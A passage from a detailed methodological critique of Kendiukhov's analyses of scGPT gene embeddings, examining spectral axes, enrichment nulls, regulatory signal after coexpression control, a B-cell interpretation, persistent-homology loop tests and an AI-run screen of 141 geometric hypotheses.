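In scGPT, axis 1 accounts for 19% of the variance among the 195 genes at the first layer and 77% at the last. Kendiukhov also reports that the participation ratio, (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴, a rough count of the directions in use, falls from 58 to 9.5 for the same genes. But if one axis accounts for 77% of the variance, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.77², or about 1.7, so the two results must come from different tables, or from one table with and without centring. Both indicate compression, but its size is uncertain.

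### Secreted proteins at one end

To interpret an axis, Kendiukhov tested the 52 genes at each end (the "poles") for enriched Gene Ontology terms. At the last layer, one pole of axis 1 is enriched for genes for proteins found outside the cell (odds ratio 6.4), and the other for genes for proteins found in the cytosol (3.0). When he shuffled the gene labels 500 times, only 2 shuffles gave an enrichment as strong.

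He then tested eight cell compartments at all twelve layers (numbered 0 to 11). Mitochondrial proteins are enriched at layers 2 to 4, endoplasmic reticulum proteins at layers 1 to 11, and extracellular proteins at every layer. He orders these as mitochondria, endoplasmic reticulum, then outside the cell, and says the model has learned the route cells use to secrete proteins. But mitochondria are not on that route, which runs from the endoplasmic reticulum through the Golgi apparatus to the cell surface. The enrichments also begin in the opposite order, with extracellular proteins at layer 0, endoplasmic reticulum proteins at layer 1 and mitochondrial proteins at layer 2.

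The basic split between secreted and interior proteins has better support, although a gene-label shuffle is easier to pass than it seems. Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, examined the same kind of shuffle in brain research. They filled 10,000 brain maps with random numbers and tested which Gene Ontology categories had genes whose expression seemed to match each map. When they also scrambled each gene's expression, the average category was significant for 0.002% of the maps. With real expression data, the figure was 1.5% in mice and 1.0% in humans, and above 20% for some categories. Genes in the same category often have correlated expression, so if one matches a random map by chance, many do. Shuffling the gene labels breaks up these groups, which makes the real category look exceptional.

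The same thing could happen with embeddings. If the genes for secreted immune proteins are coexpressed and scGPT places coexpressed genes together, they will lie towards the same end of many axes, whether or not those axes relate to secretion. Applied here, Fulcher and colleagues' remedy would be to keep the gene groups, randomise the axis, and count how many random directions through the same embeddings separate the two kinds of protein as well as the original axis does.

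A further check would be to decompose the raw expression counts from the same cells. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that a new feature should beat a model containing everything already known, and estimates that 56% of the network-neuroscience studies he evaluated had at least one analysis that tested against a weaker model. Here the known structure is coexpression. If the raw counts also have an axis with secreted proteins at one end, scGPT may simply have preserved it.

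### Interacting proteins and fourteen empty genes

Axis 2 is supposed to reflect which proteins interact. Kendiukhov counted how often both members of a STRING pair fall in the same pole. Averaged over the twelve layers, 22.6% of the 1,022 high-confidence pairs did, compared with 12.4% after shuffling the gene names.

The shuffled rate can be calculated directly. With 52 genes in each pole, the chance that two random genes out of 195 share a pole is

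2 × (52 × 51) / (195 × 194) = 0.140

The rates in the paper are lower, between 0.121 and 0.124. They fit a table of 209 genes, for which the formula gives 0.122. Kendiukhov started with 209 named genes and discovered during the analysis that 14 of them were missing from scGPT's vocabulary and had embeddings made up entirely of zeros. He writes that he excluded them from all biological tests, but the shuffled rates suggest that they were still in this one. (Fifty-two is also a quarter of 209.)

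If the real pairs include none of the empty genes, the fair chance rate for comparison is 0.140. Axis 2 is still well above it, by about 2.5 standard deviations even in its weakest layer. The weaker claims for axes 4 and 5 lose more support, because their rates of 0.158 and 0.149 are only slightly above chance.

Interacting proteins sit together on axis 2, but the reason is less clear. Kendiukhov showed that proteins with many partners don't explain the result, and that pairs with strong STRING evidence but few shared Gene Ontology terms still sit together. He did not control for coexpression, which is one kind of evidence used in STRING to identify interactions.

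He also reports that the model encodes the strength of interactions. For this he sorted 3,092 pairs into five bins by STRING score and measured how far each bin's rate lay above the null, in standard deviations:

| STRING score | Mean distance above the null |
|---|---|
| 0.40–0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.46–0.53 | 1.48 |
| 0.53–0.64 | 2.09 |
| 0.64–0.80 | 3.18 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 5.02 |

The five bins are in perfect order, so the rank correlation is 1.000. Five bins can come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If all are equally likely, one gives a correlation of +1 and one gives −1, so the two-sided p-value is 2/120, or 0.017, the lowest possible with five bins. If two neighbouring bins had swapped places, the correlation would have been 0.9. Five of the 120 orders reach at least 0.9 and five reach −0.9 or lower, so p would have been 10/120, or 0.083. A correlation of 1.000 is therefore much weaker evidence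 here than it sounds, as Kendiukhov partly acknowledges. STRING scores also measure confidence that two proteins interact at all, not how strongly they bind.

### Regulation after coexpression is subtracted

For regulation, Kendiukhov used axes 2 to 7. He scored every gene by its average similarity to the known transcription factors, and these scores separated transcription factors from their targets with a mean AUROC of 0.744. He recommends the deeper layers for this task, but in his table the AUROC is higher at layer 3 (0.789) than at layer 11 (0.688).

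Telling which factor regulates which gene is harder. For this he used residualisation, subtracting the part of each pair's embedding similarity that a linear fit on coexpression predicts. He then tested whether pairs with a recorded regulatory link still had higher remainders than other pairs.

They did not on axes 2 to 4 at any of the twelve layers, but they did on axes 5 to 7, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.148 at layer 0, the only layer for which he gives a figure. The rank-biserial correlation is 2 × AUROC − 1, so this is an AUROC of 0.574. Before the subtraction, the AUROC on these axes was 0.602, a rank-biserial correlation of 0.204. If both tests used the same pairs, nearly three quarters of the signal remained after the subtraction.

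Kendiukhov concludes that coexpression explains all of the regulatory signal on axes 2 to 4, while axes 5 to 7 contain "genuine regulatory proximity". Both conclusions are stronger than the results support. On axes 2 to 4, recorded edges ranked no higher than other pairs even before the subtraction (mean AUROC 0.492), so there may have been no edge-level signal to explain.

The signal on axes 5 to 7 could be coexpression that the subtraction missed. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) showed that regression removes only part of a confounder that is measured with noise. If 70% of the variance in measured coexpression is real and the rest is noise, the fitted slope will be 70% of its true size, and 30% of the confounder's effect will remain after the subtraction. With large samples, even a small remaining effect is statistically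 significant, and in some of the paper's simulations the false-positive rate approached 100%. Single-cell counts are noisy and full of zeros, so this is a serious possibility.

Each gene's own expression level could also explain the regulatory signal on axes 5 to 7, and Kendiukhov reports no control for it. He writes that the embedding signal survives the same class of controls that eliminated the attention signal, but the control that removed most of the attention signal was the one for each gene's own expression.

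That control matters particularly for scGPT because its input includes expression values, which could place similarly expressed genes close together from the start. (The spectral study describes the input as a ranked list, but *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) confirms that this is wrong.) The regulatory signal is strongest at layer 0, nearest the input, and falls to chance by layer 9.

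The p-values for these edges are also weaker evidence than they look. The paper lists p = 0.000 at eight layers, but *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that no permutation test can give that value. The other p-values (0.045, 0.525, 0.755 and 0.760) are all multiples of 0.005, which suggests 200 shuffles. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator, a correction that *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) justifies formally, changes zero out of 200 to 1/201, or about 0.005. That is good evidence for a single planned test, but it is far above the Bonferroni threshold for the 183 hypotheses that the study tested without correction.

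### Two tests with the wrong comparison

Some of the study's most useful results concern hypotheses that Kendiukhov abandoned. In one case, layers with a higher effective rank (genes spread over more directions) also separated transcription factors from targets better, with a correlation of 0.855. But both quantities fall with depth, and the correlation dropped to −0.045 when he controlled for layer number.

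He was right to suspect depth, but the second number is odd. The usual formula for the correlation between *x* and *y* with *z* held fixed is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Effective rank falls at every layer, so its rank correlation with depth (r_xz) is exactly −1. The classifier's correlation with depth must then be −0.855, and the formula gives 0/0. The value −0.045 must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that uses raw values instead of ranks. With twelve layers of one network, ranks can't separate the two explanations, so the result is inconclusive rather than negative.

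Another test concerned feed-forward loops, in which transcription factor A regulates both B and C, and B also regulates C. The hypothesis was that B lies between A and C in the embedding. A natural measure is how far along the line from A to C the point B projects:

t = (b − a)·(c − a) / |c − a|²

Here t is 0 at A and 1 at C. The first version of the test compared t with 0 and found an effect. But t is 0 when B projects onto A, and there is no reason to expect that to be typical of unrelated genes.

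The correct value follows from symmetry. If the three positions have nothing to do with regulation, swapping the names A and C changes nothing on average. After the swap, the measure becomes t′ = (b − c)·(a − c) / |c − a|². Adding the two numerators gives

(c − a)·[(b − a) − (b − c)] = (c − a)·(c − a) = |c − a|²

so t + t′ = 1. Since t and 1 − t have the same distribution, the mean of t must be 0.5. If B projects a quarter of the way from A to C, for example, it projects three quarters of the way from C to A. Against this baseline, the 264 loops showed nothing significant.

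If the test used only the average of t, it has a further problem. A gene that really lay halfway between its partners would also have t = 0.5, so the average can't distinguish the hypothesis from chance. The distance from B to the line would be a better measure, and permuting the labels would show how large that distance is for unrelated genes.

### A B-cell story that fits every outcome

The paper's most detailed biological claim is about B cells, a type of immune cell. In structures called germinal centres, B cells mutate their antibody genes and compete, and some of the winners become plasma cells, which secrete antibodies. Kendiukhov averaged the embeddings of seven B-cell marker genes to get a centre point, then tracked how close several transcription factors were to it at each layer.

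BATF and BACH2 moved closer to the centre, BATF from the 1,510th nearest gene to the 189th and BACH2 from the 611th to the 146th. The methods section describes a ranking of only 195 genes, so these ranks must come from the larger table. PAX5, which he calls the anchor, was near the centre from the beginning, but it is one of the seven genes that define the centre. BCL6 stayed far from the centre. He calls the whole pattern a "geometric echo" of the germinal-centre reaction.

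BCL6 should have been the hardest gene to reconcile with this reading, because *The Transcriptional Regulation of Germinal Center Formation* describes it as a master regulator of germinal centres. Kendiukhov instead interprets its isolation as a sign of its wider role in metabolism, since 10 of its 20 nearest neighbours are metabolic genes or STAT3. But he drew part of his list of metabolic genes from BCL6's neighbours, so the overlap is partly a result of how he made the list.

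The review *PRDM1-mediated epigenetic and transcriptional repression mechanisms* gives a standard account to compare with. PAX5, BCL6, BACH2 and IRF8 maintain B-cell identity, while IRF4 and PRDM1 push the cell towards the plasma fate. Leaving out PAX5, one might expect this:

| Gene | Expected position | Position in scGPT | Kendiukhov's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACH2 | Near | Moves near | Joins the germinal-centre programme |
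| BCL6 | Near | Stays away | Has a wider role in metabolism |
| IRF8 | Near | Stays away | Belongs to the plasma-cell programme |
| PRDM1 | Away | Moves near | Belongs to the same circuit as a repressor |
| IRF4 | Away | Stays away | Belongs to the plasma-cell programme |

The positions of two of the five genes match the review. Other sources agree about the genes that don't fit. According to *B-cell response in solid organ transplantation*, IRF8 helps stop germinal-centre B cells from becoming plasma cells, so it represents that fate poorly. *Regulatory mechanisms of B cell responses* reports that PRDM1's protein represses PAX5, BCL6 and BACH2. One could still explain PRDM1's position by saying that a repressor belongs near the genes it represses, but if it had been far from them, one could have said that the model separates opposing fates. It is hard to name a position for any of these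 genes that would have counted against the biological interpretation.

The study compares activation and repression in a similar way. On axis 2, activating pairs share a pole more often than chance at all twelve layers, while repressing pairs do so at only one, possibly because there are 270 activating pairs and 141 repressing pairs. In the edge-level test, repressing pairs stand out more. Kendiukhov takes both results as evidence that scGPT distinguishes the two kinds of regulation, and suggests that repression has more uniform mechanisms.

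Researchers can easily find a plausible biological story for results that are false. In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012) simulated 100 sets of fruit-fly chromosomes that had evolved without natural selection, then ran a standard search for selected genes. Every hit was false, yet in 77 of the 100 sets the hits were significantly enriched for at least one biological category. They then searched the literature on the top three genes from one set, found links to starvation, light and immunity, and wrote a convincing account of how flies from Africa adapted to Europe. They object that nobody has a null hypothesis for what "makes sense".

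The B-cell finding has other weaknesses. The analysis began with the only one of six cell types that clustered clearly, and an automated loop chose the follow-up tests with access to earlier results. Kendiukhov states that he did not validate the finding across seeds. Here a new seed only changes which cells are run through the same trained network, so even a successful repeat would not show that another training run produces the pattern. scGPT's training data are also static snapshots of cells, and its layers are steps in a calculation with no fixed relation to time in a cell. This weakens his argument that the model has learned the order of events in B-cell development, which he says it could not learn from static coexpression.

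To make the claim testable, a researcher would write down the expected position of each gene before extracting any embeddings, compute the centre without PAX5, and use new cells. They would then repeat the analysis on random sets of transcription factors with similar expression levels to see how often an equally good pattern appears by chance.

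## Loops in gene-embedding space

Singular value decomposition finds only straight directions. Genes could also lie in a loop around an empty middle, which no single axis would reveal. The 141-hypothesis screen included tests for such loops in scGPT, and Kendiukhov reports them in nearly every layer. He links them to feedback in gene regulation, such as gene A activating B, B activating C and C inhibiting A, and suggests that they reflect a fundamental property of how scGPT organises genes.

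### How persistent homology measures a loop

Six points lie at the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1, and a ball grows around each point at the same rate. When the balls reach a diameter of 1, each touches its two neighbours, and the six links close into a ring, which marks the loop's birth. The usual version of the method fills in a triangle as soon as all three of its corners are linked. At a diameter of √3, or about 1.73, every point also links to the points two steps away, the triangles cover the hexagon, and the loop dies. Its lifetime, or persistence, is about 1.73 − 1 = 0.73.

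Irregular data also produce accidental loops. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) shows this with ten noisy points from a circle. A small spurious loop appears first and soon fills in, while the true loop appears later and lasts much longer. Analysts therefore usually treat only long-lived loops as signal.

Kendiukhov's measure is total persistence, the sum of all the lifetimes, so it depends on both the number of loops and how long each one lasts. A square with sides of 0.5 closes at 0.5 and fills in at 0.71, so it adds 0.21. Fifty such squares add up to 10.4, far more than the hexagon's 0.73. A high total can therefore come from many small gaps between genes, without any prominent ring.

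### Eleven of twelve layers in lung

For each test, Kendiukhov sampled 350 genes and reduced their averaged scGPT embeddings to 20 principal components, the positions along the 20 axes of greatest variance. He compared the total persistence with that of 20 feature-shuffled copies. The screen used immune cells and two sets of lung cells, so its three "tissue domains" cover two tissues. When *PLOS ONE* published the study in July 2026, Kendiukhov added kidney cells, which the AI loop had never used, and a rerun on immune cells:

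| Cells | Layers with p < 0.05 | Mean excess over the shuffles (lifetime units) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 11 of 12 | not given |
| Second lung set | 12 of 12 | 12.5 |
| Immune | 12 of 12 | 12.1 |
| Immune, rerun | 10 of 12 | 13.8 |
| Kidney | 6 of 12 | 9.7 |

The rerun had two fewer significant layers even though its mean excess rose, so the number of significant layers is unstable with 20 shuffles. The drop is larger in kidney, where Kendiukhov calls the replication partial. In lung, the strongest result came from layer 0, the layer nearest the input, which is a reason to check whether the loops are already in the input vectors or in an untrained network.

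He also varied the sample size and the number of components, and tested whether loops persist when the analysis alternates between two separate sets of genes. The signal stayed positive throughout. These checks make it less likely that the signal is a fluke of one gene sample, but they can't compensate for a weak null model.

### Where p = 0.006 may come from

Kendiukhov reports p = 0.006 for layer 0 in lung but doesn't explain how he obtained it. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The real score was 3.21 standard deviations above the null mean, so a normal approximation would give a one-sided p of about 0.0007, which doesn't match the reported value either.

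A better candidate is Fisher's method, which he uses elsewhere in the paper to combine tests. It turns several p-values into one statistic:

X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

If the tests are independent and all the null hypotheses are true, X follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per test. The screen used three random seeds. If the real score exceeded all 20 shuffles for each seed, every pᵢ is 1/21, X is 18.27 and the combined p-value is 0.0056, which rounds to 0.006. If a single shuffle for one seed had reached the real score, the combined p-value would have been 0.0097. This also fits his report that nine of the twelve lung layers had p < 0.01.

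If this reconstruction is right, the p-value of 0.006 is valid only to the extent that the seeds are independent. Each seed gives a different sample of genes, but all the samples come from the same trained network, and some genes may appear in more than one. If all three runs had used the same genes, they would amount to one test, and the p-value would be near 0.05.

The same floor on p-values explains why one of the two loop hypotheses in the journal version fails the Bonferroni correction for 141 tests. The correction requires a p-value below 0.00035, but three seeds with 20 shuffles each can't produce one below 0.0056, so a test of this kind would fail however strong the loops were.

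### Why a cloud without a ring can beat the feature shuffle

Feature-shuffled point clouds spread out in many more directions than the real one, so even an elongated cloud with no loop would differ from them.

Part of the difference may arise because the shuffled cloud is smaller. In the spectral study, Kendiukhov shuffles the 512 original dimensions. If he did the same here before reducing to 20 components, the shuffled cloud would lose more of its variance than the real one, because its variance is spread over more directions. Suppose that 20 components keep 95% of the real variance and 50% of the shuffled variance. Typical distances in the shuffled cloud would then be √(0.50/0.95) ≈ 0.73 times those in the real cloud. Lifetimes are differences between distances, so total persistence would be 27% lower even if the two clouds had the same shape.

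If he instead reduced the embeddings first and then shuffled the 20 components, the test would be much stricter. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so shuffling them leaves their variances and correlations roughly unchanged. Beating that null would point to structure beyond correlation, and the loop result would be better evidence than Kendiukhov claims. His methods section doesn't give the order of the two steps.

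*LocaLeJEPA* (2026), a study of image models, removes the effect of scale by dividing all distances by the median distance before computing lifetimes. It also measures the longest loop lifetime instead of the total, and uses data that must contain a loop: 72 photographs of an object as it rotates through a full circle. Across 100 objects, the median longest lifetime was 0.387 in the raw pixels and at most 0.196 in the models' embeddings. For gene embeddings, an excess of "12.1 lifetime units" is hard to interpret without a comparable benchmark showing how a known ring scores.

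High-dimensional noise can also hide a ring that does exist. Damrich and colleagues placed a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. On average, the noise adds 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to the squared distance between any two points. Two points that were almost touching are now about 2.5 apart, and two on opposite sides are about 3.2 apart instead of 2. With all distances so similar, the true loop no longer stands out from the spurious ones.

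Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, proved a general version of this. If the number of points stays fixed while the number of noisy dimensions grows, the measured births and deaths do not converge to the true ones. A form of principal component analysis that rescales the components limits the error but doesn't remove it. Damrich and colleagues object that this method requires knowing the true number of dimensions, which researchers rarely know. They recommend distances based on random walks between neighbouring points, and used them to recover the known loop of the cell cycle in single-cell data. Kendiukhov's reduction to 20 components should help with noise, but without a positive control like the cell cycle, it's unclear how well his procedure detects a real ring.

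### A perfect ring can fail the rewiring test

Kendiukhov also compared the loops with those in a degree-preserving rewiring of the nearest-neighbour graph. The AI loop refined this control over six rounds, and none of the 24 tests in those rounds was significant. He concludes that the loops depend on "fine-grained neighborhood structure rather than robust global geometry".

But any shape in a cloud of points, including a circle, depends on which points are neighbours. A calculation with an ideal case also shows a more specific problem with the test.

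If 350 genes are spaced evenly around a perfect ring and each is linked to its 12 nearest neighbours, six on either side, the graph has 350 × 12 / 2 = 2,100 links. A connected graph with *E* links and *V* nodes has *E* − *V* + 1 independent cycles, so this one has 1,751. Triangles between close neighbours fill in almost all of these cycles, leaving only the large ring open.

Rewiring keeps the number of links at 2,100 and therefore, if the graph stays connected, the number of independent cycles at 1,751, but it destroys most of the triangles. A random graph in which every node has 12 links contains about 11³/6, or 222, triangles on average. Each triangle can fill at most one independent cycle, so more than 1,500 loops stay open.

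If distance is the number of links between two genes, each open loop in the rewired graph lasts at least one step, so total persistence is above 1,500. The perfect ring has a single loop that is born at one step and dies at 20, so its total persistence is 19, far below the null's. The ring would easily exceed the null if the measure were the lifetime of the longest-lived loop, because every gene in a random graph this dense is within a few steps of every other, and no loop can last long.

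Real neighbour graphs also contain many triangles. In the spectral study, the clustering coefficient (the share of a gene's neighbour pairs that are also neighbours of each other) was more than 9 standard deviations above its null in all 36 tests. *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity* (2026) describes the same effect in networks of neurons, where triangles from high clustering fill in the loops as weaker connections are added to the graph.

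Kendiukhov doesn't specify in either of his methods sections how he turned the rewired graphs back into distances, so the size of this bias in his 24 tests is unknown. It would help to know whether the real scores were above or below the rewired ones. If they were far below, the test could hardly have come out positive. As it stands, we can conclude little from the failure about whether scGPT's genes form a ring.

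### Null models between the two extremes

A better null would keep the overall shape of the cloud and remove only the ring. One candidate draws random points from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ̂ as the real data, that is, the same variances and correlations:

X* ~ N(0, Σ̂)

*A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims* (Topaz, 2026) applied this idea to Mapper, which summarises a data set as a graph. Researchers use Mapper to look for subtypes, for instance of a cancer. The only earlier null model for such graphs used uncorrelated points with equal variance in every direction. Topaz proved that, in an idealised setting, correlation alone makes groups in the graph look different, even when the data come from a single population. He re-examined four published analyses, of breast cancer, brain tumours, votes in the US Congress and basketball players. After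 he accounted for outliers, none showed more separation between groups than the matched null.

The matched null should work rather well for loops. Points on a circle have the same covariance as a round cloud that is densest in the middle, so the null fills the hole and a real ring's longest loop should stand out. For subtypes, Topaz's own simulations were less favourable. His test missed two clearly separated groups every time, because their separation is part of the covariance. The test would also produce too many false positives if gene embeddings contain extreme values. Its false-positive rate was about 5% for normally distributed data, as intended, but 23% for skewed data and 79.5% for heavy-tailed data.

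The brain-organoid study used another intermediate null, which preserved each neuron's firing rate and the population's overall activity. Loops exceeded this null in 14 of 18 recordings from lab-grown brain tissue. The other four included the two smallest networks and two three-minute recordings in which the scrambled data also contained loops. The paper also warns that when the null produces almost no loops, a recording with any loops counts as significant.

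The equivalent test for scGPT would keep the model's input unchanged and look for loops in the raw expression profiles of the same 350 genes, and in scGPT with random weights. If the loops were equally strong there, training would not have created them.

Researchers could also test each loop separately. Bobrowski and Skraba (2023), in *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis*, use the ratio of a loop's death to its birth, π, which doesn't change when all distances double. In a wide range of simulated and real data, the ratios of noise loops followed a single distribution after a simple transformation. Their formula can be rearranged to

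p ≈ exp(−0.56 × ln π / *G*)

where *G* is the geometric mean of ln π over all the loops in the data set. Suppose there are 200 loops and a typical one dies at 1.1 times its birth distance. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 200 loops, a loop would have to survive to about 4.1 times its birth distance. The universal distribution is a conjecture that rests on experiments, and it fails for points with very regular spacing. But a test like this would identify the significant loop and the genes on it, which total persistence can't do.

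### "Robust" in one paper, a failure in the other

In the screen's summary table, Kendiukhov gives persistent homology the verdict "Robust" and lists the failed rewiring tests as a separate negative finding. In the spectral study, he writes that the same kind of signal "did not survive rigorous controls" and presents it as an example of how weak null models create false positives. (A table in that paper calls the result "Partial".)

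The two papers probably describe one experiment, since both report 11 of 12 layers under the feature shuffle and 0 of 24 tests under rewiring. The spectral study states that all its analyses used immune cells, but in the screen the 11 of 12 result is for lung, and the result for immune cells is 12 of 12.

"Inconclusive" fits the evidence better than either "Robust", which the journal version still uses, or the harsher verdict. "Robust" is defensible in a narrow sense, because the excess over shuffled embeddings recurred across gene samples and settings, although less reliably in kidney. It is misleading as a verdict on loops, because the feature shuffle may not separate a ring from an ordinary correlated cloud. The harsher verdict goes too far, because even a perfect ring could fail the rewiring test.

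### From a ring of genes to feedback

Even a well-established ring would be poor evidence of feedback regulation. A feedback loop is a closed chain of directed effects in a regulatory network. *Identification, visualization, statistical analysis and mathematical modeling of high-feedback loops* (Nordick and Hong, 2021) studies these chains for the behaviour they produce, such as oscillation or several stable states. Persistent homology uses only distances, which are the same from A to B as from B to A, so it cannot detect the direction of an effect.

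Three genes can never form a loop in this method, because the triangle between them fills in as soon as the third link appears. Kendiukhov's own example, a feedback loop in which A activates B, B activates C and C inhibits A, would therefore produce no loop on its own, wherever the three genes lay. A longer feedback loop would register only if each gene were close to the next and far from most of the others, and regulation alone gives no reason to expect that.

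A ring can also arise without any feedback among its genes. Suppose that expression follows the cell cycle and that each gene peaks at its own phase φ. In a cell at phase θ, the gene's expression above or below its average is

cos(θ − φ) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ

Each gene's expression is thus a mixture of the same two patterns, with weights cos φ and sin φ, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. If the genes peak at different times throughout the cycle, they form a complete ring. One external clock could drive all of them without any gene on the ring affecting another. If scGPT places coexpressed genes together, it would reproduce this ring.

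Loops are more naturally linked to feedback when the points are cells. A cell with an oscillating regulatory network passes through a series of expression states and returns to the first, so a sample of such cells can trace a closed path. Flores Bautista's doctoral thesis at Caltech applies persistent homology to cell atlases to look for signatures of gene regulation. But these loops can have other explanations. *Clustering-independent analysis of genomic data using spectral simplicial theory* re-examined loops among developing neurons and found that regulation of cell proliferation was the most over-represented process among the genes localised around them.

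Kendiukhov reports one result that connects cycles to regulation. He counted the independent cycles in the neighbour graph at a series of distances and used the counts to predict regulatory edges, which raised the AUROC by 0.006. He takes this as confirmation of the loops by an independent method. But the number of independent cycles equals the number of links minus genes plus separate pieces of the graph, so it mostly measures how densely the genes are packed. Every triangle also counts as a cycle, whereas persistent homology fills triangles in.

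Researchers could test this directly by checking whether the genes on the longest loop take part in the directed cycles recorded in TRRUST more often than equally well-studied genes elsewhere in the embedding, and whether their order around the loop matches the order of regulation. The cell cycle is the obvious rival explanation, so they should repeat the test after removing cell-cycle genes.

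## An automated screen of 141 geometric hypotheses

The loop tests were part of a much larger search. Kendiukhov wanted to know whether scGPT's embeddings contain curved or clustered structure that follows gene regulation, but there are far more candidate shapes than one person could test by hand. He automated the search with two AI roles, both run by OpenAI's Codex 5.3. The "brainstormer" proposes hypotheses. The "executor" writes and runs a Python script to test each one on stored embeddings, then reports effect sizes, p-values and a verdict of pass or fail. The brainstormer then reads all the results and proposes two to four more hypotheses, building on ideas that worked and dropping those that didn't.

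In 52 iterations the pair tested 141 hypotheses, numbered H01 to H141. In a typical test, a classifier predicts which pairs of genes are regulatory edges, first from a baseline and then with a new geometric feature added, and the score is the gain in AUROC. Each test samples 160 to 350 genes from immune cells, lung cells or the second lung set, labeled "external-lung".

An executor that chooses its own statistics can make mistakes even when its code runs without errors. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 detected outliers in its data, applied linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. The AI loop in Kendiukhov's spectral study made a similar mistake by comparing feed-forward loops with a baseline of 0 instead of 0.5.

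### Splits and thresholds

To keep the classifier from memorising genes, Kendiukhov splits the pairs in two ways. The source-disjoint split keeps the transcription factors in the test pairs out of training, and the target-disjoint split does the same for target genes. He writes that the two splits together ensure that no gene appears in both training and test pairs, but each test uses only one split. Under the source-disjoint split, a gene with many recorded regulators can be a target in both training and test pairs, so a classifier can still score better by favouring pairs that end in such genes. Holding out both the factors and the targets would prevent this, though it would leave fewer pairs to test.

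Three sets of cells and two splits give six groups. For each group, the executor computes the null-gap of the gain. The null models are the feature shuffle (20 to 24 copies), the permutation of edge labels (120 to 200), graph rewiring, and the label permutation within coexpression bins (the coexpression-matched null). The strictest audit uses whichever null has the highest threshold:

strict margin = observed gain − max(95th percentile under each null)

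Suppose a feature gains 0.050, and the 95th percentiles are 0.010 under the feature shuffle, 0.030 under label permutation and 0.060 under the coexpression-matched null. The gain exceeds the first two percentiles but not the third, so the feature's strict margin is 0.050 − 0.060 = −0.010.

### Distances along the surface

If scGPT's genes lie on a curved surface, two genes can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like the tips of a horseshoe. Distance along the surface might then identify regulatory edges better than straight-line distance does. Kendiukhov measured distance along the surface as the shortest path through the nearest-neighbour graph. This raised the AUROC by 0.013 over straight-line distance, and the gain was significant in both splits at 7 of 12 layers.

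Diffusion distance did slightly better, with a gain of 0.017. It compares where random walks from the two genes end up, so it reflects all the paths between them. The executor tried four walk lengths and kept the best, which inflates the gain a little unless it made that choice on training pairs alone. Under the coexpression-matched null, the gain fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three sets of cells. About half the advantage therefore seems to come from coexpression.

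The other half does not have to come from curvature either. A graph of a few hundred genes in 10 to 20 dimensions is coarse, and a gene with many links has short paths to most others whether or not the surface is curved.

The best single measure of geometry was the triangle defect (H70), with a gain of 0.026 and a positive null-gap in every group. Kendiukhov describes it as the amount by which the distances among three genes deviate from the triangle inequality, and reads it as a sign of curvature. The usual formula is

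defect = d(a, b) + d(b, c) − d(a, c)

But this number is positive for any three points that don't lie on one line, even in flat space. A flat right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 has a defect of 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, and doubling its size doubles the defect. The measure therefore depends partly on how far apart neighbouring genes are, and the gain of 0.026 may reflect crowding around regulatory genes.

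He argues that the triangle defect captures "truly independent geometric structure" because it survived a control with a random third gene. But that control doesn't change the pair, so any coexpression between its two genes remains. He also mentions a "hard-null calibration" but doesn't say whether it matched pairs by coexpression, as the control that halved the diffusion gain did.

A screen can discard a signal because it has the wrong sign, as happened with another curvature measure. H23 predicted that regulatory edges would have high Forman curvature, a property of links in a graph. They had low curvature instead, with AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.39, and Kendiukhov counts the hypothesis as a failure. Reversing the ranking gives AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.66, well above the 0.54 he reports as a positive result for genes sharing a cluster. In its simplest form, the Forman curvature of a link is 4 minus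 the combined number of links at its two ends, so low values probably just identify genes with many neighbours. A degree-matched null would have tested that explanation.

### Bridge curvature: 24 positive rows and no passes

Bridge curvature (H95 and H97) had one of the largest raw effects in the screen, with an average gain of 0.079. The gain was positive in all 24 rows, where each row is one test under one combination of settings. If the rows were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, all 24 would be positive about once in 17 million times. But bridge curvature did not pass the null-gap test in any of the six groups.

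Both results can be true because a row counts as positive if its gain is above zero, and a scrambled version of the test can also produce a gain above zero. In all six groups, the 95th percentile under the null was at least as high as the observed gain, so at least about 5% of scrambled runs did as well as the real data. The classifier must have used something that the scrambling preserved. That could be the number of links per gene, but the cause remains unclear because Kendiukhov neither defines bridge curvature nor names the null it failed.

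A biologically annotated "finite-state grammar" (H111) had an even larger gain, 0.112, and was positive in all six groups but passed in only one. According to Kendiukhov, at least 15 hypotheses had gains above 0.03 but failed the strict nulls. A paper that reported only gains over the baseline would have presented many of them as discoveries.

Still, zero passes out of six is weaker evidence against bridge curvature than it seems. If the real gain were at the 90th percentile of the null in every group, none would pass, but Fisher's method would combine the six p-values of 0.10 into 0.006 if the groups were independent. The six groups share one network and many genes, so the correct combined p-value would be higher. The positions of the real gains within their null distributions would be more informative than the number of passes.

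### Signed motifs and the TRRUST annotations

Kendiukhov considers H123 the strongest finding of the screen. It combines a partition of the neighbour graph into communities, which are clusters of genes with many links among themselves, with the sign (activation or repression) that TRRUST gives to a regulatory edge. The classifier learns whether two genes share a transcription factor with a known sign, and whether their communities fit that sign. An early version (H116) gained 0.078 over the triangle-defect baseline. H123 gained 0.094, was positive in 22 of 22 rows and passed in every group.

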